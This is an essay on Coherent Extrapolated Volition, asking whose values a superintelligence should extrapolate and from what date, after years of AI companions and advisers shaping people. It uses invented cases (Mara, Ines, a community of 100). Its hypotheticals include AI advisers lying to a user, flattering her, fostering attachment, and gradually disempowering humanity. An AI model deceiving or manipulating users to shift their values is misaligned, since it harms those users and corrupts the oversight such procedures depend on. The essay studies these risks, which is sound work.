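# Choosing whose values to extrapolate, and from what date, after years of AI influence

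## Why a gradual transition makes the starting point matter

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a machine act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on what they ask for. The best known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Any such procedure has to start with the wishes of particular people at a particular time, which it can then improve. If powerful AI arrives over many years, the choice of time seems more important than it did in 2004, because people will have spent those years talking to AI systems, taking advice from them and in some cases befriending them.

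### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done exactly what Fred said. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd to call that helping him, since Fred will open the box, find nothing and wish he had chosen the other one. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, which he would have chosen had he known one simple fact.

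Extrapolation means working out what a person would want if their knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding improved in specified ways. In the box example, the improvement is so small that most people would make it without noticing and just say that Fred wants box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about making AI systems pursue the right goals, gives a similarly everyday example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the host brings lemonade.

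Harder questions require longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky next makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he wants an AI's code to look like. Fred has no view, and to form one he would need years of schooling and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that Freds whose lives diverged during those years would probably write different AIs, and he calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He uses "distance" to mean roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. Fred would agree with a short-distance volition as soon as someone explained it to him, but a long-distance one would make no sense to him.

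A machine cannot observe a person's volition directly, so it has to compute Fred's from a description of him and any other information it has, such as which box holds the diamond. The description could be a complete readout of his brain state or only a rough model of his mind. When a correspondent asked how this would work, Yudkowsky described an idealised process of reaching into a person's mind, adding knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believed after another fifty years of growing up. However long that process runs, it starts from one brain at one moment.

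### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky also specified that they should have "grown up farther together", because he wanted the extrapolation to include how people affect one another.

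Arbital lists three ways to improve the individual. The first is knowledge, as with the diamond. The second is considering arguments. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family, for example, might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is self-understanding, together with some self-control. Yudkowsky's example is again Fred, who has decided to murder a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's own ideals, rather than a rule imposed on him, overrule his desire, and they can do so only because he already has them when the extrapolation begins.

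On Arbital's account, "coherent" means that the machine would act where most extrapolated people predictably want the same thing, such as not being turned into paperclips, and leave alone matters on which they would still differ, such as pizza toppings. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong and settled wish in 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one in 60%, although he came to regard his detailed rules for such weighing as provisional. If anything like this holds, a change in what people want might alter the outcome if a large minority held to it firmly, even without a majority.

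Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent constitution. Its main task is to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating, a legislature, or no such AI at all. Its programmers therefore have to do well enough on the first attempt, but not perfectly.

Yudkowsky allows that different acceptable definitions of volition might all lead to much the same end, or might settle into different ends, each best by its own standard. He does not claim that a poor start would correct itself, and he accepts that the programmers choose where the process begins. He is writing about definitions, but the point also applies to people, because the extrapolated people would choose the successor to CEV. If they began with different values, they may choose a different successor, and the power to replace the procedure would then preserve the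 difference instead of removing it. Elsewhere he says that extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self", which depend on when the extrapolation starts.

### The extrapolation base

The extrapolation base is the set of people from whom the extrapolation starts, each as they are at some moment. Defining it means choosing which people to include and which moment to use.

One choice is whose values to extrapolate. The base could include everyone alive, only the people who built the AI, the dead as well as the living, or other mammals. Arbital's entry discusses all of these and settles on living people, largely because that is a simple rule that includes everyone who could object to being left out.

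The other choice is the base date, the moment at which the procedure takes those people as they are. "Everyone alive" doesn't determine this date, because a woman of forty was also alive at thirty and may have wanted different things then. The early texts discuss the date only briefly. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers would start from "humanity's billions as they exist today", and Arbital's entry refers to currently existing humans. Neither phrase distinguishes the day someone designs the procedure from the day someone runs it.

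An entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of CEV took place, is more explicit about time. It treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means and ties that meaning to each person "at a single moment in time". Under this theory, a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. Your later self would want something other than what is right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of the brain you have now.

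That seems the correct thing to tell someone still deciding whether to swallow the pill, but it helps less with someone who swallowed it ten years ago. The theory ties what he now means by "right" to the brain he has now, and extrapolating that brain may give a different answer than extrapolating his earlier one. The answers may match if extrapolation removes the pill's effects. But an engineer who has to choose between the two brains needs a reason that the theory of meaning does not supply.

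The choices of people and date also interact. Over ten years, hundreds of millions of people die and more than a billion are born, so moving the date changes who is in the base as well as what its members are like. Some of those who enter it late will have no self from before powerful AI to go back to.

### Fast and gradual transitions

Launch is the moment when someone runs the extrapolation procedure and it begins to guide a powerful AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky pictured a project that solves the technical problems and sets a superintelligence running before any rival can. In such a fast takeoff, AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming within perhaps days or months. The people alive at launch are then nearly the same people who lived before powerful AI, and they have had no time to grow up with it, rely on it or love it. Because people at launch are almost the same as they were before AI could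 influence them, it is easy to overlook that there is a choice of date.

In a gradual transition, people live with increasingly capable AI systems for years before very powerful AI arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this might affect culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their main worry is that small improvements in AI could permanently deprive humans of influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI staging a coup. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare partly because ideas and practices needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. They think AI is the first technology that could gradually take over every role human thought plays in culture.

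Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is quite pleasant. AI companions replace colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners, and they offer patience and affection that most people cannot reliably get from one another. Kulveit and colleagues grant that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they object that people would be far less able to steer where culture goes next.

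Kulveit and colleagues make their most important point for the choice of base in a footnote: culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI comes to shape culture, then it also shapes the wants from which any extrapolation at launch would start. This is also a problem for their own measure of alignment. They count a social system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, so a system can score well by changing what humans want. They reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but CEV has no independent measure of welfare, because it was supposed to find out what people care about by starting from what they want.

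Arbital's entry considers having an AI predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that prediction. It rejects the idea, partly because the AI would itself affect the answer, and partly because, even if the AI did nothing, people might by then have blissed themselves out while tinkering with their own brains. Extrapolation was meant to avoid this by using specified improvements instead of whatever history happens to do to people. The argument looks more awkward with a gradual transition than it did when AI was expected to come quickly, because a base date at launch would include some of that history. The procedure would start from what civilisation thinks after ten or twenty years of AI influence, including any changes AI systems have caused in people's beliefs, attachments or values, intended or not.

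Nobody knows how long the interval would be. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* grants several optimistic assumptions about a slow transition for the sake of argument. It guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, some 10 to 80 years after the transition, though its author thinks 80 is very unrealistic. The essay argues that safeguards about as powerful as CEV would have to arrive early, before AI systems had evolved into things that care about nothing we value. Human values can also drift over those years, which is a separate reason the launch date matters.

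*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes several gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Progress might stall, and the loss of human influence might never become permanent. Even then, the problem of the base date would arise if a great many people used AI for some years and someone later launched an extrapolation procedure.

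The years of AI use have already begun. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports 1.2 billion users a week, about one in seven living people. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same number for ChatGPT. This is the company's own count, and it includes people who only ask for a recipe. It doesn't measure whether AI changes what people believe or value, which is a question for experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests one way ordinary use could still matter. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win on cost and their work expresses somewhat different values, culturally important work will drift away from what people would have produced on their own. This mechanism is a conjecture, but people already work with AI in many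 workplaces.

### Mara

Suppose that Mara is thirty and values human friendship above any other company. She starts talking to an AI companion. She keeps her friends, holds down her job and is not unhappy. Ten years later she values the AI's company as much as her friends'. The superintelligence then launches, and it is to help settle, among other things, how far the future should be arranged around people spending their lives with one another. Should the procedure start from Mara at thirty or at forty?

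The starting point may make no difference if Mara at forty wrongly believes that her companion misses her between conversations. She is then in Fred's position, the extrapolation corrects the mistake, and both Maras may end up wanting the same thing. But she may have no such illusion. She may know how the company trained the system and what it earns from her, and value the companion anyway. Mara at thirty, given the same facts and a truthful account of the next ten years, might be won over or appalled, so more knowledge does not guarantee that the two will agree.

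More self-understanding does not resolve the difference between Mara at thirty and Mara at forty either. Fred's ideals overruled his hatred of Steve, but Mara's ideals may themselves change. At thirty she wishes to be a loyal friend to other people, and at forty she may wish to be unprejudiced against non-human company. Yudkowsky would also have the procedure check whether the person wants each desire included in their volition, but Mara could sincerely reject the attachment at thirty and sincerely accept it at forty. The LessWrong entry adds the safeguard that extrapolation should ignore arguments that work by hacking the brain. As stated, this covers arguments the person would meet during the extrapolation, but not those she met in the ten years before launch.

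The best reason to think the date is unimportant comes from what CEV was meant to do. Arbital's entry asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence, given that they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. CEV was supposed to be an answer that even they could have used without ruining the future. If extrapolation can reach a decent result from values like theirs, ten years of pleasant conversation should make little difference. But that is only CEV's aim, and nobody has extrapolated even one person's values. What Yudkowsky says about spread gives some reason for doubt. The Greeks' case is also different because no one taught them to love glory in order to influence what a superintelligence would later do on their behalf, whereas by the time of launch somebody may have had that motive for influencing Mara.

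Contamination is AI influence that makes a person's present values a worse starting point for extrapolation. A legitimate change is a change of values that deserves to count in the base, whatever caused it. Mara's new attachment might be either, and nothing in her story so far shows which. Starting from her values at thirty would remove the companion's influence, but also everything she learned over the next ten years from her friends, her work and her mistakes. Starting from her values at forty would keep all of this, including the companion's influence.

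## Arguments about which people to include

Choosing between Mara at thirty and Mara at forty decides which version of one person goes into the extrapolation base. Somebody also has to decide which people to include at all, and in a gradual transition the list of candidates changes while people are still arguing about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the base a free parameter of CEV, meaning a setting that the designers must choose before the procedure is fully defined. He points out that even "everybody" leaves open what to do about embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people born in the future, animals and digital minds.

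One option Bostrom describes is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. He thinks the exact boundary may not matter much, because the doubtful cases are few compared with the billions of adults inside it. That is plausible for embryos, but much less so for everyone who dies or grows up during a fifteen-year transition.

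### The case for living people

Yudkowsky makes his fullest case for "existing humans" in Arbital's entry on CEV, starting with why he leaves out other mammals. He argues that if animals ought to have a say, extrapolated humans will discover this and give them one, whereas including animals in the base from the start might build in a mistake. He adds that an animal's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be appalling. He then notes that both arguments would work equally well for a project that wanted to extrapolate only its own members. They too could say that their extrapolated selves will include everyone else if that is right, and that strangers' wishes might conceal something horrible.

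The case therefore rests mainly on another argument, which is about avoiding conflict. Yudkowsky wants a rule that gives people no reason to fight for control of the first superintelligence. He thinks "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. Living people, unlike other mammals, can protest, withdraw their support or try to take over the project.

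The dead are a harder case for him. He admits that some of them contributed, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, and that their wishes are less likely to be alien than animals' wishes. He answers that including all the living covers everyone in the current political process. A supermajority of the living could still choose to add the physicist Leo Szilard, and if they don't, Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

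Yudkowsky includes very young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they, like the dead, will not object to how an AI is designed. He thinks it is worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead, partly because the living will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Relatives of anyone excluded might also take offence, and exceptions would complicate the boundary. His argument here is therefore partly moral, unlike his mostly political argument for excluding the dead.

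Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the programmers who build the AI are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed testing advice about whom to include by deleting the adviser's name before reading it. If Dennis advises that Dennis should own the world, deleting his name leaves no recommendation. Yudkowsky also imagined unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what they would want an atheist American Jew to do if he were writing a superintelligence. They know he would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims, so the best they can ask is that he include the whole world. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the same advice.

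Arbital's entry gives contributors one special power, a yes-or-no vote on whether everyone's CEV may run. The machine would extrapolate the contributors separately, weighted by their contributions, and use the result to decide the vote. They could block an outcome they found too horrible to allow, but not edit it.

### Rival ways of counting

A reader who commented on an earlier version of the entry doubted that living people are such an obvious choice. The reader imagined a quarrel in which one person wants equal weight for everyone alive, and another wants it for every creature whose values a machine could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants people weighted by their current influence in the world. An old-fashioned man wants to include every human who has ever lived, and a mother of many children wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The reader found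 none of these positions so natural that people who held the others would have to concede.

The commenter also argues that equal weighting would undermine the aim of avoiding conflict. The obvious way to stop people fighting over the AI is to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would instead take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators have now, and these groups are well placed to cause trouble. The commenter accepts that superintelligence will create so much wealth that people who only want happy, normal lives need not care about their share. But many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and those wishes compete however rich everyone becomes.

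The commenter is right that several weightings have a natural description, but Yudkowsky doesn't need living people to be the only natural choice, as long as more people would accept it than any other. Giving everyone alive equal weight requires no estimate of wealth, contribution or future descendants, and outsiders could check fairly easily whether a project had done it. The point about defection seems a more serious problem for methods of this kind, because the people who would have to carry out the rule are the ones who lose most under equal weights.

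### The same case after fifteen years

Suppose people agree today to extrapolate the values of everyone alive, and launch comes fifteen years later. "Everyone alive" could then mean everyone alive at the time of the agreement or everyone alive at launch. These groups would differ because some 800 million people will have died in between and well over a billion will have been born. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote of the six billion people whose lives were then at stake, and something like a billion of them have since died.

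The political argument now supports two different lists of people to include. One is the people alive at launch, since only they can object then. The other is the people whose cooperation the project needs in the years before launch, including voters, officials, investors and engineers, some of whom will not live to see the result. An eighty-year-old woman who helps pay for the work can, unlike Szilard, refuse to contribute today if she learns that her wishes will drop out of the base when she dies. A child born in year ten has no part in the original agreement, but by the time anyone acts on it, he will have relatives and will soon have opinions of his own.

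Agreement in advance matters a good deal to Yudkowsky. He hopes that people can commit now to what others will later do with an AI, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on the experiment that would settle it. Arbital's entry concedes that such agreement is easier before the answer is known. Even if nobody had run an extrapolation, fifteen years of polls and elections would give people a fair idea of which values were becoming less common. People who held those values would have a reason to insist on using the original population, while everyone else would have a reason to insist on the new one.

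The remaining argument, that the living can always vote to admit others, gives no reason to prefer one list over the other. People alive at launch could decide to consult the dead, but a base made up of the original population could equally decide to admit people born since. Relying on either group to admit others would also be risky.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret explains the risk of leaving people out with two deliberately bad versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and the other only those of men. Either might turn out well, since the chief executive or the men might, on reflection, care about everyone equally. But everyone else's interests would count only as far as the included people cared about them, and Moret thinks we should not take that chance if we could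 include everyone. He also accepts Baum's argument that the designers cannot leave the AI to decide standing, meaning whose views to include.

Moret, writing about animals and digital minds, is pessimistic partly because humans care most about those who are close and similar to them. The people born over fifteen years are the children and grandchildren of those already here, so outright neglect is less likely. But a grandmother may want her grandson to be happy and still vote against the life he wants. If the machine acts only on broad agreement, a minority inside the base may also be able to keep others out, a danger Bostrom calls an ungenerous blocking vote.

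Yudkowsky's moral argument for including the powerless is the least weakened by the delay. Newcomers will live in the future that the AI shapes, which is a good reason to count them whether or not they can protest. The argument gives little reason to count people who die before launch, and it doesn't settle whether to include the survivors as they are or as they used to be.

### One hundred people

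An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. In a community of 100 adults, 70 hold some value V, such as Mara's old conviction that human friendship comes before any other companionship. Over the next fifteen years, 20 of the adults die, including 14 who held V. Twenty young people who grew up with AI reach adulthood, and 6 of them hold V. Of the 56 original holders still alive, 12 drop V after taking advice from AI systems. Nobody else changes their mind.

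| Who is in the base | People who hold V |
|---|---|
| The original adults, as they were at the start | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors as they were at the start, newcomers as they are at launch | 62 of 100 |
| Everyone alive at launch, as they are at launch | 50 of 100 |
| The launch population together with those who died | 64 of 120 |

V has 20 fewer holders in the launch population than in the original population. Eight of those losses come from replacement, because 14 holders died and only 6 new ones arrived. The other 12 come from people changing their minds. The count of 62 separates the two causes because it includes the new people but excludes the changes of mind.

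The deaths alone do not change V's share, because 70% of those who died held it (14 of 20), as did 70% of those who survived (56 of 80). Replacement changes the share only because the newcomers differ from everyone else. A designer who worries about replacement is therefore worrying about the young, and adding the dead to the base only dilutes the young's influence. If the base consists of the launch population and the dead, V's share is 64 of 120, or 53%, which is closer to the launch figure than to the original one.

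Neither number measures AI influence, because some of the 12 might have dropped V over fifteen years without AI advice, and young people disagreed with their grandparents before chatbots existed. Suppose 10 of the 20 newcomers would have held V if they had grown up without AI. Then ordinary generational change accounts for four of the eight lost to replacement, and AI influence for the other four. Counts at two dates can't establish this split, which would require a comparison group or a very good model of how people would have grown up without AI.

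The table counts people before extrapolation, which may reverse some of the changes it shows. If the 12 gave up V because an AI adviser told them something false, correcting the falsehood may restore it, bringing support for V in the launch population to 62 without consulting anyone's earlier self. The 14 newcomers never held V, so a correction cannot restore it, though they might acquire it if they knew more. Extrapolation is therefore better suited to undoing some changes within people than to undoing the replacement of some people by others.

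Whether the difference matters depends on how much agreement the machine requires. If it acts on a value only when at least 60% of people hold it, V qualifies with the original and mixed populations but not with the launch population. Yudkowsky's provisional rules for weighing wishes required more consensus to steer the future into a narrow outcome than to rule one out. Under such rules, the people who hold V at launch might still be able to prevent a future without human friendship, even though they could no longer bring about a future built around friendship.

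### Leaving out the people AI has influenced

Excluding the people AI has influenced most, or giving them less weight, may seem the simplest way to deal with that influence. The nearest precedent is a filter in Arbital's entry. If the contributors vetoed everyone's CEV, the AI would extrapolate all existing humans again, but discard any extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's welfare or bother to extrapolate their wishes. The contributors would then vote on that result, and a second veto would shut the AI down safely.

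Yudkowsky justifies this filter by what he calls poetic justice: someone who would happily have excluded others cannot consistently complain when they exclude him. This justification does not extend to a filter on exposure to AI, because someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for ten years has not excluded anyone and can consistently demand a vote. The filter in the entry also depends on how a person would treat others after extrapolation, whereas hours of AI use describe only what happened before it.

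Exposure to AI is also a poor guide to its influence. In the community of 100, many of the 44 people who kept V may have taken as much advice as the 12 who dropped it, and a rule based on hours of use would remove both groups. If the designers remove only the 12, support for V rises to 50 of 88, or 57%, but they exclude people for changing their minds in one particular direction. To be even-handed, they would also have to exclude anyone who took up V after talking to an AI, and do the same for every other value, which might leave hardly anybody.

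Milder versions of exclusion have little effect. Giving each of the 20 newcomers half a vote lifts V only from 50% to 52%, but every young adult would count for half as much as their parents. A rule against AI users would also disenfranchise a large part of humanity at the start of the transition, since OpenAI's own count of its weekly users already exceeds a billion. The staff of AI companies would probably be among the heaviest users, and few of them would work hard to launch a machine that ignored their values.

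Another possibility is to rely on people who have never used AI. Suppose that 10 of the 80 survivors are non-users and 9 of them hold V. Then 90% of this group holds V, well above the 70% who held it before anyone used AI. The figure is so high because people who prize human company are more likely to avoid chatbots, so it doesn't estimate what the other 90 people would have valued in a world without AI.

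AI also influences people who don't use it. Their friends, teachers and newspapers use it, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about culture, much of what reaches non-users will have passed through AI systems first. CEV also extrapolates people's effects on one another, so if non-users grow up further alongside everyone else in the extrapolation, AI will still influence them indirectly. If they grow up further only with one another, a minority who share an unusual taste, say ten people in a hundred, will decide how everyone lives.

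One could defend a filter by comparing it to weighting by wisdom. Designers might give more say to people they knew were wiser, and perhaps AI influence makes people less wise. Yudkowsky's remarks on programmers count against both proposals. He assumed that whoever happened to build the first superintelligence had no special moral privileges, and he wanted to refer the question back to humanity because even the wisest people alive might get it wrong. Choosing whom to disenfranchise would be a very large privilege, and after fifteen years the people making that choice would have spent those years using AI themselves.

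His test of deleting the adviser's name is useful here. An abstainer who recommends counting only abstainers still singles himself out by description, and so does a heavy user who wants weight to follow experience with AI. People alive now do something similar when they recommend counting "people alive now". With the date deleted, their advice becomes "count whoever is alive when the rule is made", and a later generation could follow it exactly by making a new rule that excluded today's people. People alive now would do better to recommend counting people as they were before AI could shape them. The reason for that rule does not depend on who is speaking, but it needs an account of why such shaping is bad, and the rule cannot apply to everyone.

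### People raised with AI

A designer who distrusts Mara's companion can go back to her earlier self, who formed her values before she met it. This cannot be done for her niece, Ines, who is born in the first year of the transition. An AI tutor teaches Ines to read, and she talks to it when she is lonely. She is fourteen at launch, so Bostrom's option of living adults gives no vote to her or to anyone else born during the fifteen-year transition. People who are twenty at launch do get a vote, and they have talked to AI since they were five.

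A designer might extrapolate from Ines as a baby, before she had the tutor. Yudkowsky's discussion of infants, which was not about AI influence, suggests that this would go badly. The idea that a six-month-old should become an adult human is in its parents' minds, not its own. He warns that extrapolating the infant's wishes alone might turn it into a kind of super-infant that never becomes a person in the ordinary sense. He wonders whether humanity would instead require immature minds to grow up first, so that a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further.

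But the designer would have to choose the particular adults, friends, books and lessons in the imagined childhood. If that childhood includes the AI tutor, it produces somebody much like the real Ines. If it leaves the tutor out, the designer must decide what replaces it, perhaps an overworked teacher with thirty other pupils or perhaps an attentive aunt, and each substitute produces a different young woman. The real Ines could reasonably object that a stranger had received her vote, and that the stranger's opinions depended on which childhood the designer preferred.

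Substituting the earlier values of Ines's parents would be no better. It would give her parents extra votes and Ines none, so Moret's warning about people who count only through others' concern would fully apply to her.

The remaining option is to include Ines as she is. The drawback is that a company that raises enough children can change the base without persuading a single adult. In the community of 100, returning people to their earlier selves cannot raise V above 62 as long as the newcomers are counted. Parents, schools and governments have always had some of this power over the young, and nobody treats it as a reason to deny a vote to people who had a strict upbringing. If someone deliberately trained the children to want what suited the trainer, the objection is to the training. A designer would need a test that detects this kind of influence without also disqualifying everyone who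 grew up with an AI tutor.

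## Arguments about which moment to start from

Ines has no version of herself from before AI, but her aunt does, and so will most adults at launch. A designer who includes them still has to choose which version of each person to extrapolate. The choice would be harmless if every version of a person led to the same result. There is some reason to hope for this, because extrapolation gives people true beliefs, lets them hear the arguments they missed and shows them their own motives. This should remove any effect an AI had by misleading them.

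### What extrapolation can undo

Suppose an AI adviser told Mara, wrongly, that her old friend Tom had been mocking her, and she dropped him. Extrapolation corrects the false belief, which removes her reason for the grudge. This works even if nobody remembers the adviser, because the procedure compares her beliefs with the facts regardless of where those beliefs came from. One-sided advice is nearly as easy to correct. If the adviser gave her only the case for moving abroad, the extrapolated Mara also hears the case for staying.

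Other changes would be harder to undo, most obviously changes in what a person is attached to. A man moves to a town because an advertisement lied about the weather, and twenty years later he loves the place. Telling him about the lie will not make him want to leave, since his love no longer depends on it. Similarly, Mara's fondness for her companion may have begun with flattery that she now sees through, but it may no longer depend on that flattery.

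An AI can also change the standards by which a person judges arguments. Suppose Mara has come to think that a good conversation is one in which nobody gets annoyed, and that a careful person checks her reactions with an AI before trusting them. During extrapolation, she hears the argument that quarrels are part of what makes friendship worth having. She considers it fairly by her own standards and finds it weak. Hearing more arguments will not help much if she judges them all by the same altered standards.

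Yudkowsky makes a related point when a correspondent suggests following the wisest people instead of everyone. The procedure has to take its definition of "wiser" from somebody's present judgment of wisdom. He allows that one could work out what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, repeat the process with that improved Fred, and continue until the answer stops changing. But each round uses the standards from the previous one, so if an AI adviser altered Fred's standards before the first round, the alteration may persist through all the others.

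Lost interests are perhaps the hardest case. Mara sang in a choir at thirty. Nobody talked her out of it, but her evenings filled up, and at forty she no longer wants to sing, though she has no false beliefs about singing. Yudkowsky's procedure can discard a desire she disowns, but it can't test whether she would endorse one she has already lost. Fifty years of imagined growth might bring her back to the choir if she happened to meet the right people during that time.

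### One procedure, two endings

Extrapolation would probably undo much of the effect of deception, but less of the effect of other influences. Whether the remaining effects matter depends on how sensitive the procedure is to small differences at the start. Different versions of one person might settle at different endpoints, as Yudkowsky thought different definitions of volition might. In his image of a climb from the foothills, two walkers who start a mile apart on the same mountain will meet at the top, but two who start only a few yards apart may reach different summits if a valley runs between them. The size of the change in Mara over ten years is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect.

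Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives reasons to expect that extrapolating a person's values from different starting points will lead to different results. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The idealised version usually has full information, but Carlsmith doubts that this would remove the effects of accidents of biography, because the order in which people learn things can matter. Somebody who reads a certain book before having a certain experience may end up with different values from somebody who does both in the reverse order, even if each eventually reads and experiences everything.

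Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist hears about it and learns that it would convert her too. Her idealised values then depend on whether her idealised self reads it. Beforehand she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the book had opened her eyes. Carlsmith can find no further fact that settles which description is right, because on the idealising view there is no truth about value apart from what the idealised person ends up valuing.

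Mara talked with her AI companion from age thirty to forty. If the designer extrapolates her values from age thirty, he has to decide whether to include those conversations, and he can leave them out or balance them with others. If he starts from age forty, the conversations have already influenced her, and the company that built the companion has partly made that decision for him.

There are two ways to resist this. One is to hope that most sensible procedures, applied to most versions of a person, give much the same answer. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, but nobody has shown that it holds for even one person. The other is to accept his conclusion that people cannot forever aim to approximate an idealised self and have to create themselves, often here and now. On that view, Mara spent her ten years making herself rather than drifting around some fixed answer, and extrapolating from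 her values at thirty would discard that work. This is a decent argument for a late date, though it is weaker the more of the work her companion did.

### Mara's free evenings

Some invented figures can help compare the possible dates. At thirty, Mara wants to spend 90 of every 100 free evenings with human friends. That number falls by 4 a year, reaching 50 at launch, when she is forty. She would have lost ten of those 40 evenings anyway, because she is busier and more tired. She loses another ten because she falsely believes the companion misses her, and the remaining 20 because of an attachment that involves no factual mistake. Suppose that each cause removes the same number of evenings every year, and that extrapolation restores only the evenings lost to the false belief.

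| Starting point | Evenings with friends, after extrapolation |
|---|---|
| Mara just before powerful AI | 90 |
| Mara at forty in a world without AI | 80 |
| Average of Mara from thirty to forty | 75 |
| Mara at launch | 60 |
| Base renewed as Mara changes, ten years after launch | 30 |

The last row assumes that the trend continues. There is no row for a base of all humans who have ever lived, because almost none of them met an AI companion and Mara's own view would hardly count. If extrapolation could undo the attachment as well as the false belief, Mara at launch would come out at 80, the same as in a world without AI. She would still not match her thirty-year-old self, because at thirty she had not yet grown tired.

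### At launch, or just before powerful AI

People at launch have the great advantage that they can be examined directly. Yudkowsky's procedure needs a readout of a person's brain or a good model of her mind, and Mara at forty is available for either. Mara at thirty survives only in old messages, photographs and memories, including her own, which the following ten years have influenced. The people at launch will also live with the result, and they know what living with AI is like. When Mara at forty says that an evening with her companion is worth having, she is drawing on her experience of several hundred such evenings.

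The problem with a base taken at launch is that it lets AI influence part of its own instructions. A designer tells the machine to do what people want, after similar machines have spent years changing what people want. No one has to intend this, because an assistant that people enjoy will alter their tastes whether or not its makers have heard of CEV. A court that learns a will was drafted by its main beneficiary questions the will before carrying it out, even if the person signed it willingly. On the figures above, a launch base counts the effects of 20 evenings of AI influence as part of what Mara wants for the future.

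Starting from people as they were just before powerful AI removes those 20 evenings. It is also more practical than starting from a more distant past, because people of the 2020s have left an enormous quantity of writing, video and survey answers for a machine to study. The main objection is that these people have no developed views about much of what the machine will have to decide. Few of them have thought seriously about copying minds onto computers, redesigning their children's genes or spending most of a life in a virtual world. The views they do express on these subjects are naive and will look more so every year.

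That objection is decisive against a machine that simply obeys old opinion polls. It is weaker against extrapolation, which was designed for people who, like the hunter-gatherer Fred, lack the relevant views. But these people would need years of imagined study to form those views. The longer that study lasts, the more ways it could go, and someone has to choose what it covers.

Yudkowsky's provisional rules would make the machine more cautious in such cases. Distant and unpredictable selves would lose most of their power to demand things but keep much of their power to forbid them. A machine that started from Mara at thirty might therefore prevent many futures that horrified her but have little basis for choosing among the rest, which some people would consider an advantage.

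A gradual transition also has no clear starting date. Many people already use AI, so "just before powerful AI" could mean 2022, this year or the last year before a superintelligence. A designer could instead use a personal date and take everyone as they were before their first extended use of an AI. Mara's values would be taken from age thirty and her neighbour's from age fifty-five. This would suit Mara's case well, but it would combine versions of people from different years who never coexisted, and it would still not exclude any AI influence that had reached them through others.

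### Averages and the whole human past

Averaging people's values over several years limits the influence of any single month. If a campaign changes what people want four weeks before launch, less than 1% of a base drawn evenly from the previous ten years will reflect the change. The designer also doesn't have to defend the choice of one particular day.

When influence is slow, a moving average delays the drift but doesn't reduce its rate. If a value drifts by the same amount every year, its average over the last ten years equals its level five years ago, which is why the average in the table is 75, halfway between 90 and 60. If launch slips by a decade and the window moves with it, the average falls to 45, the same drop as without averaging. Fixing the window in advance, say from Mara's thirtieth birthday to her fortieth, would keep out later drift, but the designer would then have to defend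 two dates instead of one.

It is also unclear how to average one person's values at two different ages. Mara at thirty is appalled by a life spent half with a machine, and at forty she is content with it. Nobody has ever held the view halfway between these for reasons of her own. The sensible approach would be to extrapolate a Mara from each year separately and let them vote. They might agree about a great deal. Where they disagreed, the outcome would depend on how many Maras came from each period, and therefore on which years were included.

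The longest possible window includes everyone who has ever lived. About one in fourteen of them is alive now, so even if AI had influenced every living person, thirteen-fourteenths of the people whose values are extrapolated would be free of that influence. Including everyone also avoids the assumption that the generation alive when the machine is ready should speak for the whole species.

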